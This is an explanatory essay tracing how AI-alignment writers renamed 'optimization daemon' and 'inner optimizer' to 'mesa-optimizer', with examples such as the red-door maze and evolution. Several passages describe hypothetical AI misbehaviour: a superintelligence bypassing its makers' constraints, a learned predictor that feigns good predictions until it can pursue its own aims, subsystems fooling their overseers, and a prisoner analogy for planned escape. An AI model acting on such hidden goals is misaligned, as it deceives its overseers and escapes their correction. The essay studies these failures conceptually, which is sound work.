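# "Inner optimizer": the earlier name for "mesa-optimizer"

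## What is an inner optimizer, and what was the idea called before?

An inner optimizer is a trained AI model that itself runs an optimization process, possibly towards a goal its designers did not choose. The term is used in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The idea was called an "optimization daemon" from 2015 or 2016 and an "inner optimizer" around 2018 and 2019. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimizer" in June 2019. The current wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, uses the newest name as its heading and gives the other two as earlier names for the same concept. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Mesa-Optimization* page shows that editors replaced the older term almost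 word for word, changing a sentence that called humans "optimization daemons" of natural selection to call them its mesa-optimizers.

"Daemon" was a slightly broader term than "inner optimizer" or "mesa-optimizer". It covered any optimizer that arises when something else is heavily optimized, whether or not machine learning is involved. The two later terms usually refer to a model produced by training.

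### Training as a search

Programmers train a neural network by choosing an objective, such as an error to minimize or a reward to maximize, and running an algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score. The algorithm is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that helps. Since every setting of the parameters is a different model, training amounts to a search through an enormous space of models for one that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call the search algorithm the base optimizer and the criterion it uses to choose between models the base objective.

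A model found this way might follow fixed steps, or it might do some searching of its own. The 2019 paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches over parameters, as does a planning program that compares possible plans.

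A bottle cap is not an optimizer. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, and one could describe it as maximizing the amount of water kept in, but it runs no search and represents no objective. Its designer did the searching, by going through possible designs for one that would hold water, and gave the cap a purpose but not a goal of its own. According to the paper, image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, because training optimizes them for low error but they do not optimize anything themselves.

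One example in the paper of a network that does meet the definition is TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent (one trained by reward) that looks ahead through a tree of predicted states before it estimates the value of its actions. TreeQN's designers built the tree search in. The worry is that training could produce a similar algorithm that nobody asked for, because planning is a good way to score well. The paper cites experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms as a reason to think this possible.

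There would then be two optimizers, the training process and the model it had produced. The paper calls the model the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and calls the criterion it uses to choose between its outputs the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, which the training process optimizes, but they don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to yield good performance in training. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers wanted.

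The definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is strict but tentative. The paper is mainly concerned with systems that push the world in a coherent and unsafe direction, and it assumes that internal search is enough to make a system behave that way. A footnote concedes that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such behavior.

### The maze with red doors

The paper gives a toy example of how the two objectives can differ. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red. Suppose also that nothing else in them is red. Then "reach a door" and "reach something red" give the same score to everything the agent could do there. After training, the agent encounters mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red.

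| Where the agent ends up | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| Training maze, at a red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training maze, at no door | 0 | 0 |
| New maze, at a blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New maze, at a red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

The base objective is the middle column. In the training rows the two columns never differ, so the reward gives gradient descent no grounds for preferring a door-seeking agent to a red-seeking one, and more training in the same mazes would not help. In the new mazes a door-seeker goes to the blue door, and the paper calls such an agent robustly aligned. A red-seeker, which the paper calls pseudo-aligned, finds its way just as skilfully to the wrong thing. (An agent might also simply get lost in the new mazes, in which case neither objective describes it.)

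The table alone cannot establish that the red-seeker is an inner optimizer, because under the 2019 definition that depends on the algorithm inside the system. An agent with only a reflex for turning towards red patches could produce the same scores without comparing any plans. The paper uses a separate term, "behavioral objective", for the goal an observer would infer from a system's behavior. Even a system that is not an optimizer, such as a bottle cap, has a behavioral objective, if only to behave as it does.

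### The example from evolution

Evolution is the standard example throughout the literature, under all three names. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, so it is roughly a search with reproductive fitness as its objective. Most of the organisms it has produced, such as plants, carry out inherited routines and don't pursue goals. Human brains do plan, but in pursuit of things other than the number of copies of their genes in the next generation. People who decide not to have children, for example, may do quite well by their own standards despite their low reproductive fitness. In the terms of the 2019 paper, evolution is the base optimizer and the brain is a mesa-optimizer with a different objective.

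Yudkowsky had already observed in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that nobody before the twentieth century had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, and that humans feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that "evolution optimized humans for fitness" is a technically incorrect shorthand, and that the case from evolution is at best weak evidence about AI. Hubinger and colleagues offered the example only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and said they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Even if Sotala is right, the example explains what the words mean well enough.

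### From Dai's message to Christiano's question

The first known statement of the analogy as a warning about AI has no special name for what it warns about. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai sent a message titled "'friendly' humans?" to SL4, a mailing list on advanced technology, and later republished it as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Dai asked why people are not faithful servants of their genes. Dai argued that genes had kept brains loyal through hardwired desires and a set of beliefs, learned in childhood, that justified having children. Birth control bypassed the desires. The beliefs lost out to what Dai called parasitic memes, ideas that spread at the genes' expense and had been evolving faster and faster since the printing press. Dai concluded that a superintelligence would find it trivial to bypass whatever desires or constraints its makers gave it, and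 might find their arguments for being kind to humans as silly as many people now find the command to fill the earth.

Dai's message anticipated the later idea but differs from it. In Dai's analogy, the genes stand for human programmers and the brain for the AI they build. The analogy has no training algorithm, and it attributes the problem to the spread of ideas, whereas later writers attributed it to the search that produced the brain. Dai therefore suggested building only one superintelligence, or stopping several from talking to each other, especially about philosophy. (Dai now thinks that part has aged badly.) By Dai's account, the message went mostly unnoticed, and people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, probably reinvented the idea around 2016. Dai remembers hearing them talk about inner and outer alignment at a workshop there and thinking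 the idea was new.

The name "daemon" comes from an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Sources differ on its date. The bibliography of *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, lists it under 2015, while LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* gives "probably in 2016". Either way, the article came before the next texts to use the word, which date from 2017.

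Arbital's *Optimization daemons* claims that a system under enough optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer. Natural selection worked on DNA until, in one case, the DNA specified a brain that could pursue its own ends. Such brains were selected because their ends at first correlated with reproduction. That correlation broke when the brains began to share what they had learned and their abilities increased sharply. Yudkowsky compares the change to crystallizing, in which pressure builds up in a system without goals until, at some point, the system becomes an optimizer. The resulting optimizer is a "daemon" of whatever applied the pressure, so humans are daemons of natural selection. The article's AI example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems and is then taken over by it. This daemon's goal is something that used to correlate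 with the amount of available memory.

The article asks that at least one of four conditions hold wherever any optimization pressure is at work:

- The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and knowably so. Yudkowsky thought all systems of the time probably were too weak, with some doubt about the "knowably".
- The thing under pressure is too limited to contain a daemon, however hard the optimization. The example is a three-layer network without feedback loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons.
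- The AI understands optimization and the daemon problem well enough to avoid creating reasoning mechanisms outside itself.
- The AI creates only reasoning subagents that share all its goals and safety properties, down to the same shutdown button.

Weak pressure and a limited search space could be required of any training run. The requirements on what the AI understands and creates make sense only if an intelligent agent is doing the optimizing, because gradient descent cannot understand the daemon problem or decide to avoid it. The article is thus mostly about a finished AGI that produces daemons inside itself. Its general definition also covers the case that later became standard, in which ordinary training produces the first dangerous optimizer, but its AI example does not include that case.

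Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, discussed the version with an intelligent agent in two posts in February 2017. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, which Taylor describes as mostly a restatement of points by Paul Christiano, appeared on 11 February. In its example, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens have reason to supply a rocket that flies, but also to fill it with robots that serve alien values. Taylor asks why the agent would ever do better by asking the aliens than by thinking about rockets itself.

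In a small formal model, a design is a string of bits that succeeds if its hash, a scrambled digest that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, begins with 100 zeros. The first bit determines whether the design is treacherous. The aliens know strings that succeed, and the agent knows none. They send a treacherous one, and the agent checks the zeros and builds it, because it cares more about having a working rocket than about avoiding treachery. This depends on the aliens knowing something the agent doesn't, which is odd when the agent is computing the aliens. Taylor argued that an ideal agent should be able to learn whatever its own simulations know and then ignore their advice. A commenter replied that extracting the knowledge might be possible but still conflict with running efficiently.

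Twelve days later Taylor partly withdrew the conclusion. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* pictures an agent as a tree, with a main goal at the top and layers of subagents with subgoals below it. Goals can be corrupted at every level, so even a maximally efficient agent will have daemons and will spend some of its resources on suppressing them. Taylor thought this might not put the agent at a disadvantage, because a daemon that took over would need defences of its own. Taylor compared this to cancer in whales. A cancer that took over a whale could not feed it, and anything able to live as a whale does must spend resources on protection against cancer. Spending on protection could still add up across levels. If the world spends 10% more on security against nations, each nation 10% more against cities, and so on down to the parts of cells, total spending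 rises by far more than 10%.

These posts made the daemon problem more precise, but they also broadened the term "daemon" to include simulated civilizations and subagents gone wrong inside a larger mind. Neither is a model that training has selected.

Christiano's post *Open question*, published by mid-May 2018, again used "daemon" for something produced by selection. In his example, one searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future. The search may find a daemon, which here means a reasoner with its own aims that predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may stop predicting and start giving whatever answers serve its aims. This is close to the 2019 account, in which an outer search produces a goal-directed algorithm.

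Christiano asked whether the smallest boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem could contain a daemon, with size measured by the number of gates. Intuitively, it could not. If part of the circuit works out whether to predict well, one could replace that part with the answer "yes", leaving a smaller circuit without the reasoning that could lead it to predict badly. This is hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning might be mixed in with the useful computation, or even cryptographically scrambled, and then no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into the smaller one. Christiano listed as the most serious difficulty that nobody clearly understood what "daemon" or "optimization" meant.

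Comments on the post exposed one ambiguity in the term "daemon". Commenters used "downstream daemons" for those that do the task as a means to a further end, like the scheming predictor, and "upstream daemons" for those that want things that used to lead to success at the task, as people want tasty food and friends. The argument about cutting out the reasoning applies only to downstream daemons. An upstream daemon may even need less circuitry, because pursuing a handful of useful subgoals directly can take less than deriving them all from the final goal. Humans, the stock example of a daemon produced by evolution, are upstream daemons, so they and Christiano's predictor had been illustrating different problems under one name. In a later LessWrong review, one user credited the post with a concrete open problem about "what are now called 'inner optimisers'".

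## Why was "inner optimizer" replaced?

By the end of 2018, some alignment researchers were using a plainer name, "inner optimizer", for a daemon that turns up in a search. The main text to use the term was *Embedded Agency*, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant first published as a series of illustrated posts. It appears in the chapter *Subsystem Alignment*, which Demski and Garrabrant (2018) posted on 6 November.

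That chapter now uses "mesa-optimizer" instead because it was revised in August 2020. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020) lists the changes, which included replacing both "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers" with "mesa-optimizers". The revision also explains why MIRI's copy refers readers to "Risks from Learned Optimization", which Hubinger and colleagues submitted on 5 June 2019, seven months after the date on the chapter. In the paper version of *Embedded Agency*, "the inner objective" is probably left over from the older wording, since the rest of the passage uses "mesa-objective".

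The earliest dated use of "inner optimizer" that survives in its original wording is in *Alignment Newsletter #32*, which GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists under 12 November. Rohin Shah, who wrote the regular newsletter on alignment research, summarized the chapter there and wrote that optimizing a neural net for some loss function might produce an inner optimizer. Shah thought this quite likely, though not guaranteed, and potentially catastrophic.

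It is unknown who coined the term or when. It may well be older than the chapter. The series' earlier introduction also contained one of the two older names, but it is unclear from the change list which one. "Inner" is also an obvious word for an optimizer found by another optimizer, so several people may have come up with it independently.

### Optimizers among the parts

*Subsystem Alignment* is about how an agent's parts can end up working against each other. Demski and Garrabrant begin with a deliberately crude agent with two subsystems. One pursues accurate beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable, fooling the first may be easier for it than doing well.

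They give three reasons why anyone would build an agent whose parts could conflict. First, the agent may need to split its task into subgoals, as when a house-building agent creates a subagent to build stairs. This will cause trouble if the subagent cares only about stairs, and not about how they fit into the house. Second, the agent may give a part only a pointer to the main goal, because the part is too small to hold all of it. The part may then learn to convince the rest of the system that it has done its job, which can be easier than doing it.

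Careful design might prevent both of these problems. But at some point the agent has divided the problem as far as it knows how and has to search for a solution by trial and error. If the search is powerful and the space of possible solutions is rich, the solution may itself be an optimizer. The earlier text introduced inner optimizers at this point. The current text gives the example of an original optimizer that wants pizza and a new one that enjoys kneading dough and chopping ingredients. The new optimizer's goal has to be useful for the original goal, or the search would not have selected it. It also has to make the problem easier, since there would be no point in running the same search again. Demski and Garrabrant therefore expect the new goal to resemble a good rule of thumb, which usually differs from the original goal.

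A reader who has just read about a subagent for stairs will easily picture an inner optimizer as another part of the same kind. In a single paragraph of the summary, Shah first warns that search "can produce subagents by accident" and then describes a neural net that, after training, is or contains an inner optimizer, so the term could refer to the whole net or to a part of it.

The difference affected how worrying the idea seemed. In a comment on the original post, nostalgebraist argued that a subsystem might be easy to keep safe even if it were very intelligent. One of the machine learning models nostalgebraist worked on only chose which items to show a user. If someone replaced it with a superhuman AI but left that output channel alone, not much could go wrong. This is reassuring as long as a larger system surrounds the optimizer and limits what its output can affect, but much less so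 if the optimizer is the entire model and the model runs the agent.

### The objection to "daemon"

Hubinger and colleagues explain in a footnote why they avoided "optimization daemon". They considered the framework behind it potentially misleading and hoped to supplant it. The term had come out of discussions of humans and evolution, they wrote, and had "anthropomorphic connotations" as a result. (Hubinger later said on AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety, that creating terminology was one of the things the paper set out to do.)

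The complaint is fair because "daemon" suggests a creature with a will of its own, while the definition in the 2019 paper requires only a search and an objective. A program that compares routes through a maze meets that definition but is otherwise nothing like a person. Even with the new word, the paper still uses humans to explain mesa-optimizers, through the same evolutionary example.

The footnote does not mention "inner optimizer", and its objection hardly applies to that name, which doesn't refer to a demon and has no obvious connection with human nature. If anthropomorphism had been the only problem, the authors could have kept "inner optimizer", the newer of the two existing names.

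### One network, two readings

After the paper came out, a commenter suggested that "outer" and "inner" might have been better choices. In reply, Hubinger gave a separate reason for dropping "inner optimizer". Hubinger said the term had "pretty consistently" led readers to think of several subsystems emerging inside a model, each acting as an optimizer, whereas the authors wanted to discuss the whole learned algorithm as a single optimizer. "Mesa-optimizer", Hubinger said, had caused much less of this confusion.

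The maze agent that seeks red things can illustrate both readings if we suppose that its network contains some kind of search. On the intended reading, the network is a planner that takes in the maze, compares possible routes by whether they lead to something red, and outputs the first step of the best one. On the other reading, most of the network consists of learned routines for reaching doors, but a cluster of neurons has become a small agent whose goal is to reach red things. This small agent has little effect during training but later takes control of the network's output. Either network could get a perfect score in the training mazes and then head for the wrong object in the new ones.

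Training could produce the planner because a better search solves more mazes, and gradient descent keeps whatever raises the score. The small agent is harder to explain. The routines around it already find the doors, so building it up would not raise the score, and if it interfered too early, training would tend to remove it. Hubinger made the general point in another comment, writing that many people who hear of "emergent subagents" imagine part of the model becoming an agent and correctly infer that this is very unlikely, because it is unclear why it would help the model get selected. Hubinger thought there was a very clear story for why training would select a mesa-optimizer.

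The misreading therefore made the worry look weak. Someone who pictured the small agent could reasonably dismiss it and think they had dealt with inner optimizers without ever considering the planner.

The two readings can agree on where in the network the search happens. A planner might use some layers to recognize walls and others to compare routes, so only part of the network searches. It would still count as one optimizer as "Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term, because the search determines what the whole network does. "Inner" correctly describes the search, which takes place inside the model, but it can mislead people about which thing is the optimizer.

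Hubinger's account is the only direct evidence of why the authors dropped "inner optimizer", and it is one author's recollection, without examples or numbers. The early discussion of *Subsystem Alignment* makes his account plausible, since readers there did talk about subagents and components. But Demski and Garrabrant had introduced the idea in a chapter about subsystems, so readers might have pictured a part of the agent whatever it was called.

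Hubinger and colleagues also introduced the new name with a warning, labeled "Possible misunderstanding", that a mesa-optimizer is not a subsystem or subagent. In deep learning, it is just a neural network that carries out some optimization process. They generally had in mind a base optimizer that is a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent that decides to create a subagent. They therefore set aside the case that had taken up much of the Arbital article and Taylor's posts, although they noted in a footnote that some of the paper's considerations still apply to it. If readers made the mistake less often after 2019, the warning may have helped as much as the new name.

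One commenter, unconvinced by the warning, repeated phrases from it and asked how the thing they described differed from an emergent subagent inside the base optimizer. Hubinger answered that "sub" was misleading because the mesa-optimizer is the entire trained model, not part of it. One could call the model "sub" to gradient descent, but gradient descent produces the model rather than containing it. Hubinger preferred "mesa" because it presents the base optimizer as "meta" to the model, which seemed closer to the real relationship.

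Another commenter did not see why part of a system would be very unlikely to become an agent. The commenter argued that if the system develops in something like an evolutionary landscape, there could be various "basins of attraction", or outcomes that selection tends to favor, and some of these could lead to subagents. The comment gives no example and does not affect the definition of "mesa-optimizer". But if the commenter is right, subagents are a second concern alongside mesa-optimizers, and the new term does not cover them, whereas "inner optimizer", used loosely, had covered both.

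### Was there also a clash with "inner loop"?

The term may also have been replaced to avoid confusion with "inner loop", which machine learning researchers already used for a training process nested inside another one. Programmers choose the optimizer in such a loop, so "inner optimizer" might suggest ordinary gradient descent to these researchers, but gradient descent is the base optimizer in the 2019 paper.

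Co-author Vladimir Mikulik recalled that the team had spent substantial time and effort on the terminology. When a commenter suggested "meta objective" as a name for the programmers' intended goal, Hubinger thought it made sense but advised against it. Anyone familiar with meta-learning, in which one learning process improves another, would take it to mean the objective of a meta-learner. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes mesa-optimization from meta-optimization. In meta-optimization, the task itself is to produce a good optimizer, such as a better-tuned version of gradient descent, whereas mesa-optimization can arise on any task where optimizing helps the model.

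Avoiding confusion with inner loops is a plausible benefit of the new name, but there is no record that it was a motive. "Risks from Learned Optimization" does not give it as a reason, and neither does Hubinger in his comments on the choice of name. When Filan asked on AXRP what "mesa" meant, Hubinger explained that a meta-optimizer sits one level above the training process and a mesa-optimizer one level below it, and did not mention inner loops. The paper also introduced the term "inner alignment", on the grounds that the problem is entirely internal to the machine learning system. That term is less likely to cause confusion, because it had no established meaning in meta-learning, but its use suggests there was no general objection to the word "inner".

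### How the new name spread

People could adopt "mesa-optimizer" without sharing the original reasons for coining it. The change list for "Embedded Agency" explains the substitution only as "matching the terminology" of the 2019 paper and does not mention anthropomorphism or confusion about subsystems.

The revised chapter and the 2019 paper do not define "mesa-optimizer" in exactly the same way. The chapter calls the original search process the base optimizer and any optimizer it generates a mesa-optimizer, whether or not the programmers wanted one. It counts an algorithm as optimization if one can naturally interpret it as doing significant computational work to find something that scores highly. The 2019 paper also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly and internally. A system could therefore be a mesa-optimizer under Demski and Garrabrant's definition but not under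 Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

Some of the new material Demski added does fit the whole-model reading. One new passage is about how far testing can justify trust in a program found by search. Suppose the program should only ever print 1, and printing 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Let BB(*L*) be the longest time a program of length *L* can take to print a 0, ignoring programs that never do. To be completely sure of a program of that length from testing alone, one would have to watch it print 1 about BB(*L*) times.

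BB is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Even if all the other programs of length *L* were easy to check, the average case would be about BB(*L*)/exp(*L*), which still outgrows every computable function. Shorter programs deserve more trust in theory, but establishing that trust by testing gets harder extremely fast as length increases. Limiting the running time does not help, because a slightly longer program can wait much longer before it prints its 0. In this argument, the possible traitor is the entire program that the search returned.

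The revision changed the name but kept the surrounding context that encouraged people to picture a rogue part. MIRI's current copy of the chapter still opens with the possibility of adversaries inside the agent and describes search as looking through a space that may contain "misaligned subsystems".

The wiki entry on LessWrong changed more gradually. An editor turned the entry on optimization daemons into one on mesa-optimization and added the line about the two earlier names. The sentence about the danger from AI took longer to catch up:

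| Version of the entry | What does the optimizing | What it may produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the renaming | An artificial general intelligence | Daemons that break alignment |
| Soon after the renaming | An artificial general intelligence | Mesa-optimizers that break alignment |
| Current | A base optimizer, such as gradient descent | A learned model that is itself an optimizer, with unexpected and undesirable properties |

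In the middle version, an editor had used the new term in the old account, where a finished AGI applies the pressure. The preceding sentence in that version still called humans "optimization daemons". Only a later edit introduced gradient descent and the account from the 2019 paper.

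## Is "mesa-optimizer" a better name?

"Mesa-optimizer" is probably the better name, though mostly because "mesa" means nothing to most readers and so doesn't mislead them. Critics have objected to both halves of the word, and one of the people who chose it later agreed with some of them. The complaints about "mesa" concern its Greek. The complaints about "optimizer" are more serious, but they apply equally to "inner optimizer".

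### One level up and one level down

The prefix describes a position in a stack of optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues put the base optimizer in the middle, with meta-optimization over it and mesa-optimization under it. If the maze agent plans its routes, the stack looks like this:

| Level | Example | What it chooses between |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-optimizer | A program that tunes gradient descent | Versions of gradient descent |
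| Base optimizer | Gradient descent | Settings of the network's parameters |
| Mesa-optimizer | The trained maze agent | Routes through a maze |

Only some training runs include the top level, and whether the bottom level exists depends on what training finds. Hubinger told Filan that when a model starts to optimize, gradient descent has become a meta-optimizer relative to it, and there is an optimizer one level lower than anyone expected.

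The symmetry is only approximate, because people normally build a meta-optimizer on purpose, while a mesa-optimizer can arise without anyone intending it. If gradient descent happens to produce a planner while training an agent to reach doors, it is not a meta-optimizer in the paper's sense, despite what Hubinger said on the podcast, because its task was to find an agent that reaches doors rather than an optimizer.

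The levels can also suggest that the higher optimizer is more powerful. One LessWrong user was bothered that "meta" usually implies something more powerful, so "mesa" ought to imply something weaker, when the worry is about mesa-optimizers that become more powerful than whatever produced them. But the levels only indicate which optimizer selects which. Humans, for example, are one level below natural selection but can plan far better.

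### The trouble with the Greek

The paper credits the idea that "mesa" is the opposite of "meta" to Joe Cheal's article "What is the Opposite of Meta?". The article was published in November 2011 in the second volume of ANLP's *Acuity*, a journal of neuro-linguistic programming, a school of coaching and therapy unrelated to AI. Cheal observed that "meta" is sometimes a direction and that no philosophical system seemed to have a word for the opposite direction. Cheal looked for a Greek word meaning "into" or "within", settled on "mesa", and proposed that to "go mesa" should mean going inside something to get more specific detail.

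Hubinger and colleagues borrowed the word but translated it differently, giving "meta" as Greek for above and "mesa" as Greek for below. Readers soon objected. One wrote that "meta" is closer to "after" and "mesa" to "within", and that the Greek for above and below would be *ano* and *kato*, as in "anode" and "cathode". Another argued that the two words are hardly opposites, since both can mean "in the midst". This critic traced the modern sense of "meta" to "metaphysics", which originally meant only the material that came after physics. The normal opposite of "meta" would then be *prin* (before), and that of "mesa" would be *ektos* (outside).

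Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues corrected the translation in one place, the forum version of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which now gives "after" and "within" and explains in a footnote that the contrast comes from thinking in layers. However, Hubinger was still giving the original translation, "above" and "below", on Filan's podcast in February 2021. In April 2022, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, which introduced the idea to a wide audience, again presented "mesa" as a Greek prefix meaning the opposite of "meta". Alexander apologized that nobody had ever used the expression "go mesa", but Cheal had proposed it more than ten years earlier.

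The corrected translation is a little awkward for the new name, because an optimizer "within" is an inner optimizer. The second critic made this point and argued that "outer optimizer" and "inner optimizer" would have been better descriptions. Hubinger replied, in part, that "inner" had made readers think of subsystems. He conceded that the justification for "mesa" was "somewhat sketchy", but thought the word mostly fine if people treated it as a new English coinage meaning the opposite of "meta". The critic agreed that borrowed jargon can avoid unwanted associations, but thought that the authors had done it poorly and that the trouble began with building the name around "meta".

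Hubinger has the stronger argument. Someone who comes across "inner optimizer" can easily think they understand it and picture the wrong thing, whereas most people who come across "mesa-optimizer" look up the definition. Those who guess instead may be wrong, but not in a way that matters much. One reader had always assumed the name came from the flat-topped hills in Road Runner cartoons, which is wrong but doesn't suggest any false theory of neural networks.

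In the same discussion, co-author Vladimir Mikulik basically agreed with Hubinger and thought that "the opposite of meta" was the right concept, but was "quite dissatisfied" with both "mesa" and "optimizer". Still, in an essay based on a 2019 talk, Mikulik called "inner optimizer" a confusing term that the team had used and then retired, and asked readers to say "mesa-optimizer" instead. This supports Hubinger's account of the change, although Mikulik did not explain what was confusing about the old term.

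### Does an optimizer have to search?

Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer has to search internally and represent its objective explicitly. In December 2019, Matthew Barnett argued in a forum post that this made "mesa-optimizer" too narrow for the problem it was supposed to describe.

Barnett's first objection was that the term "mesa-optimizer" does not fit humans, even though they are the standard example of one. By Barnett's estimate, a person making a decision usually considers at most three or four alternatives, so rules of thumb have already eliminated most options before any comparison begins. Barnett also saw little reason to believe that the comparison uses an explicit objective.

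The second objection was that a system can go wrong in the same way without searching. Barnett imagined a small neural network trained on a maze game with keys and chests, where going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning the reward. The network could learn to follow the wall until a key comes into view and then move towards it. It would look like an agent that wants keys, and it would presumably keep going after them in mazes where they were no longer useful. But it wouldn't compare plans, so it wouldn't be a mesa-optimizer.

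Barnett suggested talking about "malign generalization" instead. The term refers to a system trained on one objective doing something else after deployment, with results so bad that its makers would have preferred it to fail completely. Barnett credited the term to Hjalmar Wijk, and Hubinger pointed out that Wijk had taken it, with a slightly different meaning, from a post by Christiano.

One commenter asked whether the 9/11 attackers had searched through plans for one that served their goal. Barnett allowed that a terrorist organization's deliberations might count as this kind of search, but had been thinking of ordinary behavior, such as walking around, looking for food or working at a job. Another commenter later argued that a little explicit search may be enough to matter, using an example with three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol would walk through an open door but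 never plans to get out. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape.

Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, the chance that Carol finds them all open is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That calculation doesn't hold for Bob, who can look for a way to make all five fail at once. A prison architect should therefore treat Bob like Alice, even though he spends only about 4% of his time on escape. This is a good answer to Barnett's first objection, because people do sometimes plan as Bob does. It doesn't apply to the key-seeking network, which never plans.

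Rohin Shah strongly agreed with Barnett, but noted that their opinions were not independent because Barnett had written the post right after a conversation between them. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense. The definition also affects what researchers try. Someone who takes it literally might try to check a network's objective by looking for it in the weights, which could fail on a dangerous system that has no explicit objective.

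Mikulik agreed that the talk of mesa-optimization was too specific but thought that "malign generalization" gave up too much. Mikulik was happy to drop the theory's claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep its claim that their goals generally differ from the reward used to train them. "Malign generalization" leaves out the second claim because it doesn't mention goals. Shah also wanted people to concentrate on systems with the wrong goals, whether or not they search. Mikulik, who helped coin "mesa-optimizer", admitted to usually using the word for such systems, though this was "strictly" a misuse.

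Hubinger defended the strict definition on Filan's podcast. If a planner and a collection of rules of thumb score equally well in training, their scores don't show which one training will produce. That depends on the training process's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some internal algorithms, such as simple ones, over others that perform just as well. Nobody can work out whether those biases favor optimizers without knowing what an optimizer looks like internally. Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects for behavior and that researchers could say very little about the insides of networks. Hubinger accepted both points, but replied that the planner and the rules of thumb could behave very differently in new situations, and that this difference is the source of the danger.

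This is a good reason to study systems that search, but a weaker reason to restrict the name to them. Abram Demski argued for a broader definition in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), which contrasts "mesa-searchers" with "mesa-controllers". A mesa-controller is anything that steers effectively towards an objective, even if it works like a thermostat or uses memorized strategies. Demski argued that a non-searcher is as worrying as an equally effective searcher. If non-searchers turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case of the same problem.

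Demski also doubted that anyone could say where search ends, and described a range of methods from brute-force search to lookup tables. Finding the *x* that minimizes (*x* − 3)² shows the difficulty. A program could try thousands of values and keep the best, which is clearly a search. It could use calculus, setting the slope 2(*x* − 3) to zero to get 3 directly, which doesn't look like a search. Or it could use Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess by subtracting the slope divided by the rate at which the slope changes. If the first guess is 10, the next is 10 − 14/2 = 3, so a method designed to repeat finishes after one step. All three find the same answer, and it is hard to see why safety should depend on which one a network has learned.

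The broader definition may be too broad. Richard Ngo pointed out that any highly competent system would count as a mesa-controller. Demski responded by excluding systems that are "totally myopic", such as a program that answers each question without trying to steer the world, but was unsure how to define total myopia. Demski also considered dropping the search requirement but still requiring an explicit objective. A system can combine knowledge of its goal with knowledge of the world without trying out possibilities, as the calculus program does. But a system that doesn't represent a goal has little reason to go wrong consistently in one direction.

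None of this favors "inner optimizer". Demski's post uses the two names interchangeably and says the standard definition of both requires explicit search. If Barnett's key-seeking network is not a mesa-optimizer because it doesn't search, it is not an inner optimizer either. Only a name without "optimizer" would avoid the objection.

More than a year after writing the essay, Mikulik was increasingly convinced that it had been a mistake to call the main new term "mesa-optimization", and would probably have chosen something like "learned goal-directedness", despite its length. Mikulik had already worried in the essay that the terminology made people think of one very specific failure, and had asked readers whether they had been confused. One replied that they had believed exactly this for a very long time.

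Shah's later review of the forum series described similar effects on research. Shah wrote that the framework had caused "significant confusion" about what counts as mesa-optimization and had led people to respond to useful work on other problems with "but what about mesa optimization". It had also encouraged less useful projects, such as attempts to produce an example of a learned search algorithm. Shah still nominated the series for LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2019, because the problem had received so little public discussion before it. These are one researcher's impressions, and Shah said that some of the effects might be imaginary. None of the authors is known to have reconsidered the name in 2025 or 2026, although new posts were still linking to the series in April 2026.

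### Why "inner alignment" kept the word

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "mesa-optimizer" instead of "inner optimizer" for the system, but it keeps "inner" in "inner alignment", the name of the problem. That problem is inner because the base objective and the mesa-objective both belong to the machine learning system, whereas outer alignment also involves the humans outside it. Hubinger later explained that "outer alignment" was meant to capture the problem as people had often imagined it before, when specifying the right goals seemed to be enough.

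The paper presents "inner alignment" as its own term. Dai remembers hearing people at MIRI discuss inner and outer alignment, so the term may have been used in conversation earlier, but Dai could also be describing an old discussion in newer words.

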